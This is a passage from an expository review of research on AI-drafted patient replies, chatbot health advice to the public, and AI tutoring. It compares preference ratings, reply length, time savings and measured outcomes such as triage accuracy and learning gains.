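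The main criticism is that the researchers didn't control for length. They acknowledge that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. When they included only doctors' replies longer than the median, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4%, and with only the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, ChatGPT's lead shrank from 1.3 points to 0.5.

Length may not explain that whole drop, because doctors who wrote more may also have given better advice. The check also didn't make the lengths equal. The longest quarter of the doctors' replies had about 62 words or more, while three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT would have kept a lead at equal length.

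The study had other weaknesses. The raters were coauthors of the paper, and they didn't check the replies separately for accuracy. The doctors were volunteers on a public forum without access to the patients' records. *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a published letter, adds that this setting may have affected how much empathy the doctors expressed.

Longer chatbot replies don't always get higher ratings. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared a chatbot's and doctors' answers to health professionals' questions about medicines. The chatbot's answers were longer, with a median of 186 words against the doctors' 77, but they got lower marks for quality and contained more factual errors. The evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers almost every time, so their opinion of AI may have influenced the marks.

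### Timing doctors who had drafts

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first trials in a working clinic, at UC San Diego Health. When a patient wrote about a prescription, a test result, paperwork or a general question, the doctor saw the message with an AI draft and could start from the draft or from a blank reply.

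Fifty-two primary care doctors volunteered. The researchers randomly chose 25 to get drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. Another 70 doctors in the same departments, who hadn't volunteered, never got them. The computer system logged how long each doctor looked at a message before starting to reply (reading time) and how long they then took to send the reply (writing time). The table shows median times for 10,679 replies, with figures in bold for periods when the group had drafts.

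| | Group | Three weeks before | First three weeks | Next three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time (seconds) | Drafts at once | 26 | **31** | **31** |
| | Drafts later | 25 | 29 | **32** |
| | No drafts | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| Writing time (seconds) | Drafts at once | 70 | **60** | **65** |
| | Drafts later | 71 | 64 | **71** |
| | No drafts | 58 | 56 | 60 |
| Reply length (characters) | Drafts at once | 214 | **304** | **276** |
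| | Drafts later | 276 | 252 | **287** |
| | No drafts | 210 | 211 | 212 |

The medians are hard to interpret by themselves, since the groups started at different levels and some figures moved before any drafts arrived. The second group, for instance, was already reading for longer in the three weeks before it got them. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to all three groups:

log(time or length) = doctor + group + period + b × (1 if drafts available, 0 if not)

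The first three terms allow for differences between doctors, between groups and over time, and b is the effect of having drafts, as it was the effect of AI in METR's first trial. Reading time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and replies became 17.9% longer (10.1% to 26.2%). Writing time fell by 5.9%, which was not statistically significant (from a fall of 16.6% to a rise of 6.2%). For a doctor who had spent 26 seconds reading and 70 writing, this means about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing.

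These figures describe the effect of having drafts available, whether or not the doctor used them. Part of the extra length may be boilerplate, because replies that started from a draft ended by default with a sentence of about 90 characters saying that part of the message had been generated automatically. The researchers seem to have left this sentence out of the word counts for their examples, but they don't say whether they left it out of the main measure.

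Their examples show why drafts didn't save much writing. In one, the AI drafted a 103-word reply to a patient with elbow pain, suggesting that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the first sentence and sent a 59-word reply explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first.

### Keeping a draft or throwing it away

Tai-Seale and colleagues didn't report how often doctors used the drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied this in a Dutch university hospital, where 100 clinicians from 14 specialties sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. The researchers compared each draft with the message the clinician sent, and counted the draft as kept if at least 10% of the words matched on a standard measure of overlap.

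| | Replies | Words in draft | Words sent | Reading time | Writing time | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started blank | 390 | 49 | 34 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Opened draft, discarded most of it | 302 | 50 | 37 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Opened draft, kept it | 227 | 53 | 54 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Times and word counts are medians. Clinicians opened the draft for 58% of their replies but kept it in only 227 of 919 (about 25%). When they kept it, they spent 14 seconds less writing than with a blank reply but 19 seconds more reading beforehand, and the total time hardly differed (p = 0.69). The replies they sent this way were about 60% longer. The drafts were about equally long in all three rows, but clinicians who wrote their own text sent only 34 to 37 words. They seem to have thought a shorter reply was enough, at least for those patients.

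When clinicians kept the AI draft, short messages took 117 seconds each in total, medium ones 144 and long ones 198. The study can't show that shortening drafts would save time. A draft is usually short because the patient asked a simple question, which takes less time to answer with or without AI. Clinicians also chose which drafts to keep, and presumably kept the ones that needed little work. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to randomly give clinicians a short or a long draft for the same kind of message.

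The same problem affects the comparison between replies that kept the draft and replies written from scratch, since clinicians may have started over when the question was unusual. Everyone in the study also saw a draft, even those who ignored it, so the study didn't measure how long these clinicians would have taken without AI.

### Reviews and larger studies

Other hospitals have had similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI drafts, which were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. Most of the studies used simulated or anonymised messages, so there is much more evidence on how people rate the drafts than on how the drafts affect clinicians' work.

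An earlier review, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), reports rates of use of 12%, 17.5% and 20% at three clinics. At the second clinic, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. After the team there rewrote its instructions to the model, clinicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down but didn't use the drafts any more often.

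Unused drafts can also take up clinicians' time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages, in which clinicians used drafts about 20% of the time and responded 7% faster. Its *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message. If that saving applies only to the 20% of messages where clinicians used the draft, it averages four seconds across all messages, and clinicians would lose it by spending five seconds reading each unused draft. The researchers couldn't tell whether clinicians read the drafts they didn't use. But in a passage quoted by TechTarget, the researchers estimate that reviewing such a draft more than doubles the time spent on a message.

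*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026), the largest study so far, covers 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University's medical centre. Patients waited 8.6% longer for a reply after the hospital introduced drafts in December 2024, but the wait was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. This could be because clinicians used drafts mainly for messages they would have answered quickly anyway, or because the inbox became busier for other reasons. The share of replies sent after hours did not change significantly. Drafts were associated with fewer evening replies to daytime questions about test results, but more after-hours replies to messages sent outside working hours. A shorter wait is good for patients, but it doesn't mean that clinicians spent less time on the reply.

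### Doctors who felt less burdened

Many clinicians nevertheless like the drafts. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks before and five weeks after drafts became available. Average time per reply rose by 12 seconds, which was not statistically significant. But among the 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after, average scores fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 for mental workload, and from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4 for work exhaustion. These clinicians had expected drafts to save time and afterwards still thought they did, much as the developers in METR's study believed that AI had made them faster.

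A drop of 14 points is large, and it's hard to see how the drafts alone could have caused it. Clinicians in the study used fewer than nine drafts each, on average, in five weeks. Those who answered both surveys may have used more, and it may be a relief to have a draft available if needed. But the study had no comparison group, and people who are hopeful about a new tool may report feeling better whether or not it helps them.

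Comments from the San Diego doctors suggest the tone was part of the appeal. One liked the "empathic tone" because it felt better to send, and another said the drafts added empathy without the time needed to type it. Others called the messages "too nice and wordy" or said the drafts created more work by always recommending an appointment. In another trial covered by Hu and colleagues, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought drafts could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox, so at least some saw a benefit in the drafts without expecting them to save time.

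### What patients prefer

The raters in the Reddit comparison were health professionals, but patients also tend to prefer AI replies. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Each read up to three invented exchanges about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. On five-point scales, they rated the AI replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed.

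Ratings depend on who readers think wrote a reply as well as on its text. Respondents were 0.13 points less satisfied when told that AI, rather than a doctor, had written a reply, regardless of who actually wrote it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025) repeated the Reddit comparison with online participants, who gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies they believed a doctor had written.

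It is uncertain how much of the preference comes from length. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024), AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and clinicians' replies 254, and members of the public were more satisfied with the AI replies (3.96 against 3.05). Longer clinician replies got higher ratings, but the link between length and rating was weaker and not significant for AI replies. This would fit a preference for length that levels off in longer replies, although a rough calculation suggests that the difference between the two links could be due to chance.

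*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (2025) asked bariatric patients to rate the length of replies from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. Patients found doctors' replies too short, with an average of 2.4, and AI replies slightly too long, with an average of 3.4, which suggests that the best length is in between.

These ratings partly measure a real benefit, because patients gain from feeling cared for, but they are poor evidence that the advice is sound. Hu and colleagues describe a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. A doctor who edits the draft can remove such errors, but people who consult a chatbot directly don't have that protection.

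### Shorter and better-fitted drafts

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (2025) assessed AI-drafted replies to 139 general messages in primary care. The drafts were better at building rapport, which earns high ratings for empathy, than at giving patients the information they needed. Rapport was a strength in 51% of the drafts and a weakness in 19%, while information was a strength in only 27% and a weakness in 40%.

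Dartmouth researchers compared drafts from several AI models with doctors' replies. Medical Economics reports that the drafts were often too long, omitted follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The urgent-care journal JUCM reports that the best models reduced the expected amount of editing by 25% to 26%, which the team estimated by comparing texts rather than timing doctors. Shorter drafts should help because small changes are easier to make in a short message, according to *Writing patient messages with AI* in Today's Hospitalist.

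*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of which edits take doctors longest. Changes to clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling changes were so common that they took more time overall. Giving the model access to the clinic's calendar might therefore save doctors more time than improving its clinical interpretation.

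None of these studies randomly assigned short and long drafts to clinicians, and none measured whether patients understood the replies, wrote back less often or had better health. The closest evidence is a non-AI study, cited by Guo and colleagues, of men recovering from prostate surgery. Simpler discharge instructions were associated with fewer messages to the clinic and fewer emergency visits. Researchers could collect both measures for AI-drafted replies from existing hospital records.

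## Health advice to the public: comprehensive answers and correct decisions

People who ask a chatbot for health advice without a doctor have to describe the problem, judge the answer and decide whether to seek care themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this in a trial run from Oxford with a preregistered analysis plan.

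### The Oxford trial

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. They said which service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

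Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions they would consider. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions directly.

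| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

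Chatbot users were significantly less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, for example, the control group would succeed about 47% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

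### Where the help was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario and 69% of the time when a participant described it. Participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. So the rate fell by about 26 percentage points when participants described the scenario, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer.

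The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the participants, because nobody at home has a summary of their symptoms written by doctors. The scoring also favours long lists, since one match is enough, and a model may list more conditions than a person would bother to type. But neither objection explains why people left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had already mentioned.

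The researchers read 30 conversations to study the first loss. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model might suggest.

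The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In another, the model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency line.

Two people described the bleeding on the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words and got opposite advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes one as having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told that person to get emergency care. The other didn't mention that the headache came on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended lying down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but its more serious failure was probably that it gave advice without asking how the headache started. A sudden onset is one of the main signs of this kind of bleed,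 and a doctor would have asked about it.

The second loss came when participants chose among the suggestions. The models offered 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. In their summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that chatbots often combined good and poor recommendations, which people struggled with.

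A more comprehensive answer is more likely to include the right condition, but it also gives the reader more wrong ones to rule out. The trial can't show which effect is larger because Bean and colleagues varied neither the length of the answers nor the number of suggestions. Communication didn't account for every failure either, because Llama 3 on its own identified the right action less than half the time. Even a participant who followed its advice perfectly would often have made the wrong decision.

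### Trust without better decisions

Bean and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted chatbots and how likely they were to recommend them to friends and family, but not how satisfied they were with the answers. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing an action. Users of the other two models didn't differ from the control group.

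Participants didn't rate individual answers, so this is only indirect evidence about preference ratings. The control group also hadn't used a chatbot in the trial, so they could judge chatbots only from earlier experience. But the result suggests that trying a chatbot can improve people's opinion of it without improving their decisions.

Bean and colleagues tried a less expensive alternative to such trials, in which GPT-4o played the patient and was told that it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much better than real people using the same chatbots. The scenarios in which simulated patients did well at naming conditions were not the ones in which real people did well. Scores on medical exam questions also predicted real people's results poorly. In several cases, a model scored above 80%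 on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

### Assistants that ask before they answer

If people don't know which symptoms matter, an assistant can ask about them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes four Google studies of this approach, in which a total of 163 Americans discussed their own health questions with an AI.

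In one study, ten people compared an assistant that answered at once with one that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight preferred to wait for the answer. All ten answered at least some of the questions, and one said the questions made it feel more like talking to a doctor.

The second study had 11 participants, who compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a version trained to ask for context while also giving an immediate answer. Six preferred the version that asked for context, three preferred the ordinary one and one had no preference. Yet only one person in ten directly answered the new version's questions. The questions appeared in the middle or at the end of long answers, which people scanned instead of reading in full. Some didn't notice the questions, and others thought they didn't need to reply, including one participant who called them "rhetorical questions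 to consider".

When the researchers asked about length, the same participants tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers, even though the length probably made them miss questions meant to improve the advice. But this was a small interview study, and it differed from the first study in more than answer length. Some participants wanted help managing a condition they already knew about, so they had less reason to describe symptoms. Sayres and colleagues also write in one place that the ordinary assistant gave the longest answers, and in another that long answers from the version asking for context led people to ignore its questions.

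The team's solution was to put the answer in a side panel and leave only the questions in the main conversation. The third study tested this layout with 12 people. Six preferred it, four preferred a single column and one had no preference. Everyone wanted the answer to stay visible rather than hidden behind a button.

In the fourth study, 130 people used the ordinary assistant and the new one for at least three minutes each, in random order. The new assistant's first reply contained a specific question 88% of the time, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. People with questions about the cause of symptoms also had longer conversations with the new assistant, averaging 5.0 turns instead of 3.3.

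In a direct comparison, participants preferred the new assistant for helpfulness, for the relevance of its questions, and for how well it understood their goals and tailored its replies. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in achieving their goal, or which assistant they would use next time. The new assistant also had the two-column layout, so the study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the design. More importantly, all four studies measured only opinions, not whether participants understood their condition better or made a better decision.

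*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing evidence. The study randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a symptom assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, with either standard medical questions or questions the AI chose. For 517 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, doctors judged whether the AI had included that diagnosis among its first five suggestions.

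Each of the four interviewing versions was more accurate than the user-led one, by 27.6% on average. The standard questions led to a correct list 77.5% of the time and the AI's own questions 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. So the approach people preferred in the earlier studies also helps the AI reach the right diagnosis.

Doctors' preferences also agreed with accuracy. The doctors compared the AI's list with two that other doctors had written from the same conversation, without knowing the true diagnosis or who had written each list. They ranked the AI's list first more than half the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and it was also more accurate than the doctors' lists. But the doctors who wrote those lists couldn't ask the patient anything, so the result is weak evidence of how the AI and doctors would perform in an ordinary appointment.

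Breda and colleagues measured the AI's diagnosis, not what users concluded from it. Interviewing people should reduce the first loss in the Oxford trial but not the larger one, because users still have to choose from a list of five possible diagnoses, and the Oxford participants chose badly from an average of two. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI advice on when to seek care, proposes that assistants respond to vague questions about symptoms with a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning, instead of a long answer that mixes home remedies, emergency warnings and questions.

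### Search results, an AI overview and a questioning assistant

An assistant can also ask users how they know whether a source is reliable. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested this with 261 people in *Can You Tell Me?*. Each person had to find out whether one medical treatment works: antioxidants for female infertility, melatonin for jet lag, or traction for low back pain. According to Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, only melatonin helps.

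One group used ordinary search results. A second group also saw an AI overview above the results, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. The third group had both of these, plus a chat assistant that wouldn't answer the medical question. Instead, it asked participants how they were judging their sources and suggested ways to check them.

| | Search results | With AI overview | With overview and assistant |
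|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Confidence (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Searches made | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong overview significantly reduced accuracy, by nearly 23 points, but barely changed confidence. As in the experiments on explanations, people often accepted a wrong answer from an AI. The overview was wrong on purpose, so the result shows how much harm an error can do but not whether AI overviews help or harm people on average.

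Bink and colleagues predicted that the questioning assistant would make people more accurate and confident, and lead them to search more and open more pages. They found no significant effect on any of these. They write that accuracy with the assistant matched that of the group with search results only, but it was almost 14 points lower. The difference missed their strict threshold for significance (p = 0.043, against a required 0.0125), but that doesn't show that the groups were equal. The 9-point advantage over people who had only the overview is also uncertain, because by a rough calculation a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

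People opened an average of about 1.7 pages with search results alone, 1.2 with the overview and 0.7 with the assistant, counting those who opened none. The finding that all groups opened a similar number, 1.6 to 2.0 pages on average, is misleading because it covers only people who opened at least one. People who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't, though this may be because careful people open more pages.

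Using the assistant seems to have left people without the time and patience they needed for checking. Nearly everyone who had the assistant started with it, and conversations lasted three minutes on average in a study designed to take seven. Participants complained that it "asked too many questions instead of just giving me results". Others liked the questions, and one said, "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking". The researchers asked only for comments, so they had no ratings to compare with accuracy.

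Google's participants mostly welcomed questions, but those questions were about their own symptoms and led to a more relevant answer. Bink's participants had no symptoms to describe, and the assistant returned the work to them. People may be willing to answer questions when they can see how answering will help them.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether their users will do better too. A later study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the advice itself by giving OpenAI's health assistant 60 written cases, without human users. According to *CARE-Bench*, the assistant underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people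 could have managed at home.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers 14,420 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. An AI judge rated a larger share of them as high-risk with each newer model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The paper suggests that newer models may refuse less, answer more and keep people talking longer, and that training them to be helpful may conflict with telling people to see a doctor. If so, some of the qualities that make an assistant more satisfying could also make its advice riskier. But people chose their own models and questions, and may have taken harder questions to the newer models. Longer conversations also have more chances to include a risky statement. The AI judge rated only the text, so the study doesn't show how many people were harmed.

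A large Chinese trial could show whether a more recent model improves decisions. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a design in which people first guess what an illness is and what to do about it, then try again with either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. The sponsor, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people and finished the trial in July 2025, but does not appear to have published the results.

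## Tutoring and study: what students like, what experts prefer and what is learned

Whether AI helps people study is easier to measure than whether it helps them make health decisions, because researchers can take the AI away and give a test. A *learning gain* is a student's score on an unaided test after studying minus their score before. Some experiments skip the first test and compare randomly assigned groups, which should start out about equal.

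### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher explained a topic and students worked on practice problems. The students then took an exam on similar problems without computers, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

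During practice, one group had only their textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of full answers. The table compares each AI group with the group that had no AI.

| | Practice score | Unaided exam score | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | They had learned as much as the others |
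| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference | They had done better on the exam |

Students with GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor thought they had gained an advantage that didn't appear in the exam. A company that chose between these products by asking students how much they had learned would have picked the better one, but it wouldn't have found out that students did at least as well without AI.

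Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026) reports that most students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it. GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor didn't have this problem because the researchers had given it the correct solutions. Since the two products also differed in accuracy, we can't attribute the whole difference in exam scores to withholding answers. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so students would now copy fewer mistakes, but they would also have less reason to work out the answer themselves.

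### People who noticed that they had learned less

Melumad and Yun compared AI summaries with ordinary web searches in seven experiments with 10,462 people (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). Participants learned about a topic with one tool or the other, then wrote advice about it for a friend. Melumad writes in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025) that AI summaries are attractive because they feel like "effortless learning".

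People who had used AI felt they had learned less than those who had used web search, put less effort into the advice they wrote, and produced shorter, more generic texts with fewer facts, according to Briefly's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. In some of the experiments, Melumad and Yun gave both groups the same facts, so extra information on the web pages wasn't the only cause of the difference. They think people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine sources.

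The Turkish students may have failed to notice that they had learned less because they had just solved more problems than usual, which can feel like learning. Someone who reads a summary gets no such sign of success. But neither team tested this explanation, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

Melumad and Yun also asked 1,501 people to evaluate the advice without telling them which tool the writers had used. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these readers found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. These are again ratings of texts, and the web searchers' advice was longer. Since experienced reviewers gave higher scores to padded peer reviews, some of this difference could be length bias. The smaller number of facts in the AI users'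 advice is better evidence that they had learned less, although they may also have written down less of what they knew. The writers had little reason to make an extra effort, because their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice (PsyPost, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*).

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used unaided tests and got a more favourable result. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly allowed some students to use AI and barred the rest. About two thirds of those allowed to use AI used the ChatGPT account provided, which ran on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a five-question test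 without help. A week later, they unexpectedly had to take a ten-question test and write another essay, again without help.

On the first test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher, and the others averaged 50.0%. The first difference is statistically significant, and the second falls just short (p = 0.068). Cheating may explain some of the first difference, because students who had been allowed AI broke the rules of that test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains 17% to 22% of the effect, but the effect fell by almost half when they excluded everyone who admitted breaking the rules. They found no cheating in the second session.

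Students with AI enjoyed the work somewhat more (p = 0.063), and 88% of those who used it called it helpful. But the two groups rated their own knowledge of the topic almost the same on a scale from 0 to 10. Students' sense of how much they knew therefore didn't reflect a gain at Middlebury, just as it hadn't reflected a loss in Turkey.

Students' estimates were more accurate when the researchers asked, after the second test, how much AI had changed their score. Those who had been allowed to use AI estimated an average gain of 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Those who had not been allowed to use it thought it would have added 25.5 points. Trying AI may have made expectations more realistic, though large overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average.

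The researchers also read the ChatGPT conversations to see what students had used it for. The table shows how far each group of users scored above or below the students without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary among students). Students could use AI only for the first essay.

| How students used AI | Test, same day | Essay, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, a week later |
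|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain things (61% of users) | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| To explain and to write (27%) | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| To write for them (9%) | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The Middlebury students who had AI write for them handed in the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. The first essays alone would have suggested that this was the best way to use AI. The pattern fits the results from Turkey, where most students with GPT Base had it do the work. But only about half a dozen Middlebury students used AI this way. Students also chose how to use it, and those who wanted to learn the topic may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

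This difference in use is probably one reason ordinary chatbots harmed learning in one experiment and helped in the other. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed. The Middlebury students were older, had strong grades and could win money for correct test answers. They also had to remember facts and ideas, which a good explanation can supply. Learning to solve mathematics problems takes practice, and students who copy the answers get less of it.

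Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 14 other studies, in which AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). They also found six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners away from having AI do the work, for example by withholding answers or making them take notes. Later test scores rose in four. The type of help students get seems to matter, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of reply length.

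### Twelve AI tutors and their students' gains

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured what students learned from different AI tutors and, separately, which tutors' lesson plans experts preferred. It used material modelled on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The 2,383 participants took a 27-question test in mathematics or verbal reasoning, spent five minutes reviewing their mistakes, had an hour of tutoring, and then took a second test with new questions.

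The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI tutor, a human tutor on a video call, or a control group that watched unrelated videos. Each AI tutor saw the student's mistakes, planned the lesson, wrote practice problems and taught by text chat. The table shows the learning gains for the 12 AI tutors that taught both subjects, adjusted for starting scores. One correct answer is worth 3.7 points. The last column shows how many sessions had the tutor answer a student's reply with a message of 140 words or more that included a worked solution or calculation.

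| Tutor | Learning gain (points) | 95% interval | Sessions with a long solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 16.0 | 13.7–18.4 | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 15.7 | 13.4–17.9 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.4 | 13.1–17.8 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.3 | 11.8–16.7 | 69% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.1 | 12.0–16.2 | 71% |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 13.6 | 11.3–16.0 | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.5 | 11.1–15.9 | 94% |
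| Gemma 4 31B | 13.1 | 10.7–15.5 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13.0 | 10.9–15.0 | 89% |
| Opus 5 | 12.6 | 9.8–15.4 | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12.2 | 9.8–14.5 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.1 | 9.7–14.5 | 49% |
| Human tutors | 14.9 | 12.4–17.3 | 36% |
| No tutoring | 7.8 | 5.8–9.7 | – |

On average, students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 points more than the control group, or between one and two extra correct answers. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more. That interval falls within 4.09 points of zero, the range Northcutt and colleagues had set for calling AI and human tutoring equivalent. In verbal reasoning alone, they could not establish equivalence, and the estimate favoured human tutors by 2.19 points.

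Six of the AI tutors also passed this test individually. A margin of 4.09 points is generous, though, because it is more than half of the 7.04 points that human tutoring added over no tutoring. For Gemma 4 31B, a small model from Google that cost about seven cents per session, the interval runs from 3.93 points below human tutoring to 1.75 above it. It may be as good as a human tutor, but these data don't rule out that it provides only about half the benefit.

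The experiment had no group that worked through practice problems alone. If most of the gain came from the practice, how the tutors explained things would have made little difference. Students took the second test straight after the tutoring, so we don't know how much they remembered later.

### Experts' preferences and students' ratings

In the second part of the study, 51 experienced GRE tutors made 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans. Each time, the tutor saw a student's marked test and two plans by different AI tutors, without knowing which AI had written which plan. The tutors compared the plans on eight points, including whether the topics matched the student's mistakes and whether the practice problems were correct. The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.

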